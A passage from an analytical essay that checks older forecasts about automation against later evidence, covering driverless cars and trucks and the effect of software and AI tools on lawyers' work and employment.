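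In April 2017 Leonard, who works on self-driving vehicles at MIT, put left turns near the top of the list of challenges (Electronic Design, *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?*, 2017). Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, expected engineers to need another five to ten years to perfect them (Eponymous Pickle, *Avoiding Left Turns*, 2017). In 2018 people in Chandler, Arizona, complained that Waymo vans hesitated too long at an unprotected left turn near the company's office, and trips without a safety driver were still very rare (Robohub, *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers*, 2018). So 14 years after the book, the left turn was still a good example of something computers did badly.

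Computers can now drive in city traffic. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, covered 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars with nobody at the wheel. It found 96 percent fewer injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections than the researchers would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The study did not report left turns separately, but a badly judged left turn would usually cause this type of collision. Waymo's interest in the result calls for some caution, but bias alone would not easily explain so large a gap.

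The service still depends on people. In unclear situations, the software can send a question to remote staff, who may suggest a path but do not steer. They in effect replace the emergency driver of 2013, and one person can help many cars. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from staff. The company said so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed. Some cars stopped and blocked traffic.

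Fully automated driving is also still restricted to certain places. Leonard and colleagues, who thanked Levy among others for comments on drafts, predicted in 2020 that it would stay within limited regions and climates for at least a decade. The six areas Waymo served in early 2026 all had mild winters.

### The forecast for trucks

Levy had also forecast "modest but visible" job losses in long-distance trucking by 2023 to 2025, which was cautious for its time. FreightWaves, a trade outlet, discussed an International Transport Forum scenario in which roughly a million heavy-truck drivers would lose their jobs by 2025. *Autonomous Tech Won't Displace Truckers, Biased Studies Claim* (2018), in The Truth About Cars, reported Uber's estimate that about a million self-driving trucks would be on the road in 2028, though Uber still thought the change would be good for truckers.

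Many alarming forecasts started from too large a number of drivers. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, blamed a misreading of the government's occupational categories. They also pointed out that truckers do more than drive and that most of them work on short routes, which are much harder to automate than long ones. Estimates of the long-distance group vary with the definition:

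| Source | Drivers exposed |
|---|---|
| BusinessMirror's *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019) | About 450,000, counting hauls of 201 miles or more |
| Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) | About 400,000 long-haul drivers, out of 3.3 million truck drivers of all kinds |
| Viscelli, in *Driverless* | Up to 294,000 long-distance drivers |

Viscelli thought the lost jobs would include some of the best in the industry. New freight jobs might outnumber them, but these would be in local driving and delivery.

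CCJ's *Will autonomous vehicles take truck drivers' jobs?* describes a forecast in which the first phase of automation removes 30,000 to 80,000 jobs on easy Sun Belt routes, while people drive the first and last miles. That would be roughly 1.5 to 4 percent of the 1.96 million heavy-truck drivers whom Leonard and colleagues counted for 2018, which gives an idea of what "modest but visible" might mean.

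Nothing like this had happened by 2025. The Manhattan Institute's *Autonomous Trucking and the Truckers* reported that the company Aurora would start driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2024. Aurora started them in spring 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. By October 2025 it had reported about 100,000 driverless miles, roughly what one long-haul driver covers in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, more than in 2018.

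Levy's forecast for trucks was therefore too early. This is clearer than the result for customer service, because there were too few driverless trucks in these years to have replaced many drivers, whatever happened to demand for freight.

Later job losses may not show up clearly as layoffs. Torc, which develops driverless trucks and so has a reason to be reassuring, expects the weight of freight moved by truck to grow by about a quarter between 2024 and 2035. It also puts driver turnover above 70 percent, partly because drivers often switch employers. A trucking company with turnover that high can cut its workforce just by hiring fewer replacements.

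Taxi drivers face more immediate competition, although the national effect was small in early 2026. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides equal the work of 5,000 drivers. Leonard and colleagues counted about 370,000 taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs in 2018. The comparison is rough because many drivers work part-time and some passengers would not otherwise have taken a taxi. The losses would be concentrated in a few cities, where they could be much more noticeable than the national figure suggests.

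Levy and Murnane were wrong in 2004 about what computers would learn to do, but a truck driver who relied on their book to choose a career would have found plenty of work for the next twenty years. In 2018 Levy was right that trucks would be able to drive themselves on some long routes, but he expected this to eliminate jobs sooner than it did.

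## Legal work

Levy and his co-authors thought most of what lawyers do was beyond computers. The 2003 paper listed legal writing among non-routine tasks. In 2013 Levy and Murnane arranged tasks along a spectrum, from those that deductive rules can handle to "Human Work", which computers could not yet do at all. They put "writing a convincing legal brief" at the human end, along with repairing cars and moving furniture into an apartment. They expected a lawyer to write the brief, with computers helping by searching legal databases.

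In March 2011 the New York Times ran a headline saying that cheaper software was replacing armies of expensive lawyers. Remus and Levy opened *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* with that headline. They circulated a draft at the end of 2015 and published the article in 2017. They mainly objected that people who predicted the end of the profession had not checked how much time lawyers spent on the work that software could do.

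### What lawyers bill for

Remus and Levy took their data from Sky Analytics, a firm that analyzes law firms' invoices for corporate clients. The invoices ran from 2012 to early 2015, and those for 2014 came to $2.31 billion. Lawyers had labeled each entry with one of 114 standard task codes, which Remus and Levy combined into thirteen kinds of work. They also interviewed computer scientists, software developers and lawyers over eighteen months, then judged how much software could reduce the hours lawyers spent on each kind of work.

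The table gives their results for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. The last column multiplies the share of hours by the assumed cut.

| Expected effect | Kinds of work (percent of billed hours) | Total share | Assumed cut | Fall in all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review (4.1) | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy (28.5); document drafting (5.0); case administration (3.7); due diligence (2.0); legal research (0.5) | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5% |
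| Light | Court appearances and preparation (13.9); legal writing (11.4); advising clients (9.3); fact investigation (9.2); other communication (8.8); negotiation (3.0); document management (0.4) | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

The last column adds up to just under 14 percent, though the article reports 13 percent. Because law firms are slow to adopt technology, Remus and Levy spread the effect over five years, which gave a 2.5 percent annual fall in demand for lawyers' hours. They assumed that the amount of legal work would stay constant and that the software had not already reduced anyone's hours.

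Little of the evidence for the assumed cuts comes from law. Remus and Levy chose 85 percent for document review so as not to understate the effect. The 19 percent comes from a bank that replaced paper checks with digital images and reorganized the staff who handled problem checks. The bank then needed 470 people instead of 650, a 28 percent reduction, and Remus and Levy attributed two-thirds of it to the images. The 5 percent comes from a study of 42 medical practices, where greater use of electronic records made clinicians 5 percent more productive. Remus and Levy acknowledged that some readers might find the calculation unhelpful.

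It is still useful for seeing which judgments matter. Legal analysis and strategy alone accounts for 5.4 points of the total, more than document review, which got the headlines. Rating legal writing moderate instead of light would add only 1.6 points, but rating it strong would add 9.1 points and bring the total to about 23 percent. If legal analysis and strategy were also rated strong, the total would be about 42 percent. The total for smaller firms depends even more on the rating for legal writing, which takes up 17.7 percent of their hours.

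The billing records omit solo practitioners, who made up about 40 percent of American lawyers, and the contract lawyers whom firms and clients hire for jobs such as document review. The records also depend on how lawyers describe their time. Legal research accounts for only half a percent of hours, partly because clients dislike paying for it and billing partners may move it to another category. Sky Analytics' customers changed from year to year, so the records cannot show trends.

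Remus and Levy also used the records to dispute the common view that software mainly threatens junior lawyers. Associates in their first two years spent 8.5 percent of their billed hours on document review, compared with 1.1 percent for partners. But juniors also spent more of their time than partners on fact investigation, which involves interviewing people and was hard to automate. The common view was still partly right, because applying the article's percentages to each group gives a reduction of about 17 percent for the most junior associates and 12 percent for partners.

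### Why some legal work looked safe

In this study, document review means deciding which documents a party must hand over to its opponent in a lawsuit or investigation. Lawyers first classify a sample of perhaps one or two thousand documents as relevant or not. Software estimates an equation from those decisions, as described earlier for a judge's rulings, and applies it to the remaining documents, which may number in the millions. Lawyers then read any documents whose classification is still uncertain. A federal judge approved the method in 2012, and studies found that it often outperformed human reviewers.

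Due diligence, the checking done before a deal, also involves reading many documents, but Remus and Levy rated its exposure as only moderate. Software could find every clause of a known type in a company's contracts, but it could not reliably notice a problem nobody had thought to look for, such as a contract with a party the company could not legally do business with.

They considered legal writing harder still. Commentators had pointed to software that wrote newspaper reports of baseball games, but a baseball game has a fixed structure and a final score. In a brief, the relevant facts and the applicable law depend on each other. A lawyer can use the same precedent to support either side, and sometimes has to borrow an idea from another area of law to make a new argument. In the 2015 draft, they wrote that this took creativity and flexibility "that computers cannot exhibit". By 2017, they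 had changed this to the safer claim that computers "do not currently exhibit" them.

Remus and Levy gave three reasons why advising clients was hard to automate. First, software predicted how courts would rule, but a lawyer must also guess how an opponent will react to a settlement offer or how an agency will read a regulation. Second, many clients want a lawyer's assurance, sometimes so that they can later say in their defense that they followed legal advice. Third, a good adviser has to understand what the client is trying to achieve, and may have to talk the client out of it. Negotiation was also hard to automate because it depended on reading the other side's emotions. Online services could already settle small disputes between shoppers and sellers, but few people would have hired a lawyer for those.

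These ratings covered the present and "roughly the next decade", or until about 2027. Remus and Levy called their analysis "admittedly linear" and accepted that it might underestimate radical innovation.

### The rival forecasts

Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, and his son Daniel, the economist whose critique of Levy appears earlier, expected much more change. In a newspaper article, they predicted that machines, less-expert people and new kinds of experts would replace most professionals "within decades". In *The Future of the Professions* (2018), they wrote that in the medium term software would both help professionals and replace them at some tasks, and many would move into new roles such as designing systems that contain legal knowledge. In the long run, they expected it mainly to replace professionals.

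They argued that clients want a lawyer's judgment because they are uncertain, so the useful question is whether a machine can deal with that uncertainty better. They considered it a mistake to ask whether a machine can exercise judgment. One of their examples was a program at J. P. Morgan that scanned commercial loan agreements in seconds, work said to have taken lawyers about 360,000 hours.

Richard Susskind's own predicted dates have varied. In the Law Society of Scotland's interview *Moving up the gears*, from around 2013, he expected technology to take over many legal tasks in "six, seven, eight years or so". Later, according to Legal Futures' *Susskind*, he called short-term claims about AI hugely exaggerated and expected the great change in the 2030s and 2040s.

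In *The Great Disruption*, the law professors McGinnis and Pearce (2014) predicted that machines would enter five kinds of legal work: discovery (the exchange of documents, which includes document review), legal research, drafting documents, drafting briefs and predicting the outcome of cases. They thought that star lawyers and specialists would prosper and that litigators and counselors would go on making money, but that ordinary "journeyman" lawyers had an insecure future. According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, they expected software to routinely write the first draft of most transactional documents within ten to fifteen years. They expected briefs to be harder, but thought machines would get steadily better at producing useful first drafts.

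The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2014) agreed that lawyers who handled routine wills and house sales were vulnerable, but found it too optimistic to expect machines to take over legal research.

Remus and Levy replied that anyone who predicts radical innovation has some responsibility to explain how it will happen. Nobody can refute a forecast that relies on faster chips or an unspecified future. This is a fair criticism of the Susskinds' "within decades", but less so of McGinnis and Pearce, who gave a date and a task.

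Remus and Levy's second objection would apply even to perfect software. They imagined a program that could tell wealthy people exactly how likely the tax authorities were to audit them and reject a tax shelter. The program would not advise them to obey the law, explain its prediction or ask whether they wanted to be so aggressive. Remus and Levy concluded that lawyers should keep a role in regulating legal software. But this is an argument about what society should want from legal services, and clients may still choose the cheaper program.

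### Language models and legal writing

Early evidence on language models supported Remus and Levy's caution. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They timed the students and graded the work without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 consistently made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and unevenly.

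Newer systems did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial published in March 2025, Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students six tasks and assigned them one of two AI tools or none. The 127 students came from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. One tool, Vincent AI, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, works through a problem at length before answering. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. In five of the six tasks they also raised productivity, by about 38 to 115 percent with Vincent and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. They especially helped with complex work such as drafting persuasive letters.

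These gains are far larger than the 5 percent Remus and Levy assumed for legal writing. If all the extra productivity went into saving time, a gain of 34 percent would cut the hours for a task by about a quarter, and a gain of 140 percent would cut them by more than half. The actual savings would be smaller, because some of the benefit was better work. Students doing short exercises also don't face clients who change their stories or files with missing documents.

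Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes another randomized trial, with about 100 second- and third-year students, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent. Using AI at the start of the work did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. Schwarcz, a co-author of all three trials, thinks AI helped them grasp the legal framework in the first place. The trial cannot show whether lawyers who rely on AI for years come to understand less.

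AI tools have had mixed results on tests of legal research. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that commercial tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17 and 33 percent of questions, although their makers had advertised them as a solution to invented citations. In a comparison published in October 2025 by the testing company Vals AI, AI products scored 74 to 78 percent on legal research questions and lawyers scored 69 percent. Both tests used systems older than those available in late 2026.

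In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, courts around the world had dealt with hundreds of similar filings. The lawyers involved had found the text good enough to sign, which would have been very unlikely with the software of 2013. But a brief that cites a nonexistent case will not convince a judge who looks it up, so someone still has to check it, and the time this takes may not be fully measured in the trials.

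In the American Bar Association's technology survey, the share of lawyers using AI rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024. Trials of AI tools are better evidence of what the tools can do than surveys of their use.

Remus and Levy were proved wrong about legal writing within a decade. They correctly said that software at the time could not handle precedent and argument, but they also expected the difficulty to last. McGinnis and Pearce were more accurate about computers producing useful first drafts of briefs. Levy and Murnane's 2013 statement was accurate when they made it, but by 2026 drafting a brief no longer belonged at the human end of their spectrum.

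The forecast for advice, negotiation and court appearances has held up better, partly because it rested on more than what computers could do. Even with better software, clients can still want a qualified person to take responsibility, and rules on who may practice law are strictest in the courtroom. In an April 2026 speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice in England and Wales, said machines would probably inform or decide many disputes. Calculating damages for a personal injury, for example, is largely mechanical once a machine has all the recent court decisions. But the Master of the Rolls still expected people to be essential to developing legal principles. This division of work is close to what Remus and Levy expected, although a senior judge is not a neutral source on whether society needs judges.

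### The demand for lawyers

Remus and Levy estimated that software would reduce the time needed for the same legal work by 2.5 percent a year. This was not a prediction that the number of lawyers would fall. They said that demand for legal services would change in the long run, and that it would have to grow by at least 2.5 percent a year to offset the software.

The number of lawyers' jobs in the United States grew by about 9 percent, from roughly 790,000 in 2016 to 865,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If software had cut the hours for each piece of work by 13 percent, the amount of legal work would have had to rise by about a quarter to keep that many lawyers equally busy. Slower adoption of the software is at least as likely an explanation as such a rise in work, and the employment figures cannot show which is correct.

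Billed hours have also recovered. They were almost flat at large American firms from 2010 until Remus and Levy wrote, so the two considered it reasonable to assume constant demand. In 2024 Thomson Reuters, which tracks hours at large and midsize firms, reported growth of more than 2 percent, net of any time the software had saved.

Remus and Levy had suggested several reasons this could happen. In a lawsuit, each side's effort depends partly on the other's, so both may use the time they save to prepare more arguments. By many estimates, more than three-quarters of Americans' civil legal needs went unmet, and cheaper services could reach some of those people. Law firms that charge by the hour have little reason to work faster unless clients insist, so Remus and Levy thought client pressure would decide how quickly firms adopted the technology. There are signs of that pressure in 2026. LawFuel's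 *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reported that AT&T was cutting the number of law firms it used.

Their broad forecast that software would displace lawyers only modestly was therefore right at least through 2024. The prediction of a bleak future for ordinary lawyers had not come true by then, though totals for the whole profession could hide losses among lawyers who draft simple wills and contracts.

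New graduates are the group to watch. About 93 percent of the American law school class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, a record according to the National Association for Law Placement. But those students looked for work before firms had much experience with the newer models, and many large firms recruit two years ahead. *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (LawFuel, September 2026) reported that the law firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology positions. Hall (2026) wrote in *The Law Graduate Reality Check Shows Record Numbers, Fewer Jobs* that the statistics for law graduates looked excellent but the graduates disagreed, although the article appeared under New Zealand news and may not describe the United States.

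Other firms appear to be retraining their current juniors, judging by Ropes & Gray's 400 hours. Some lawyers are becoming "legal engineers", a new career path that *The rise of the legal engineer* (Krajelis, 2026) links to AI. The Susskinds had predicted a similar move. None of these reports counts jobs across the profession, so they are early signs at most.

Junior hiring may fall even if software saves senior lawyers just as much time, because a firm that needs fewer hours can hire fewer graduates much more easily than it can remove partners. The old billing records would not fully explain such a fall, since the most junior associates spent 10.1 percent of their hours on legal writing, compared with 12.5 percent for more experienced associates.
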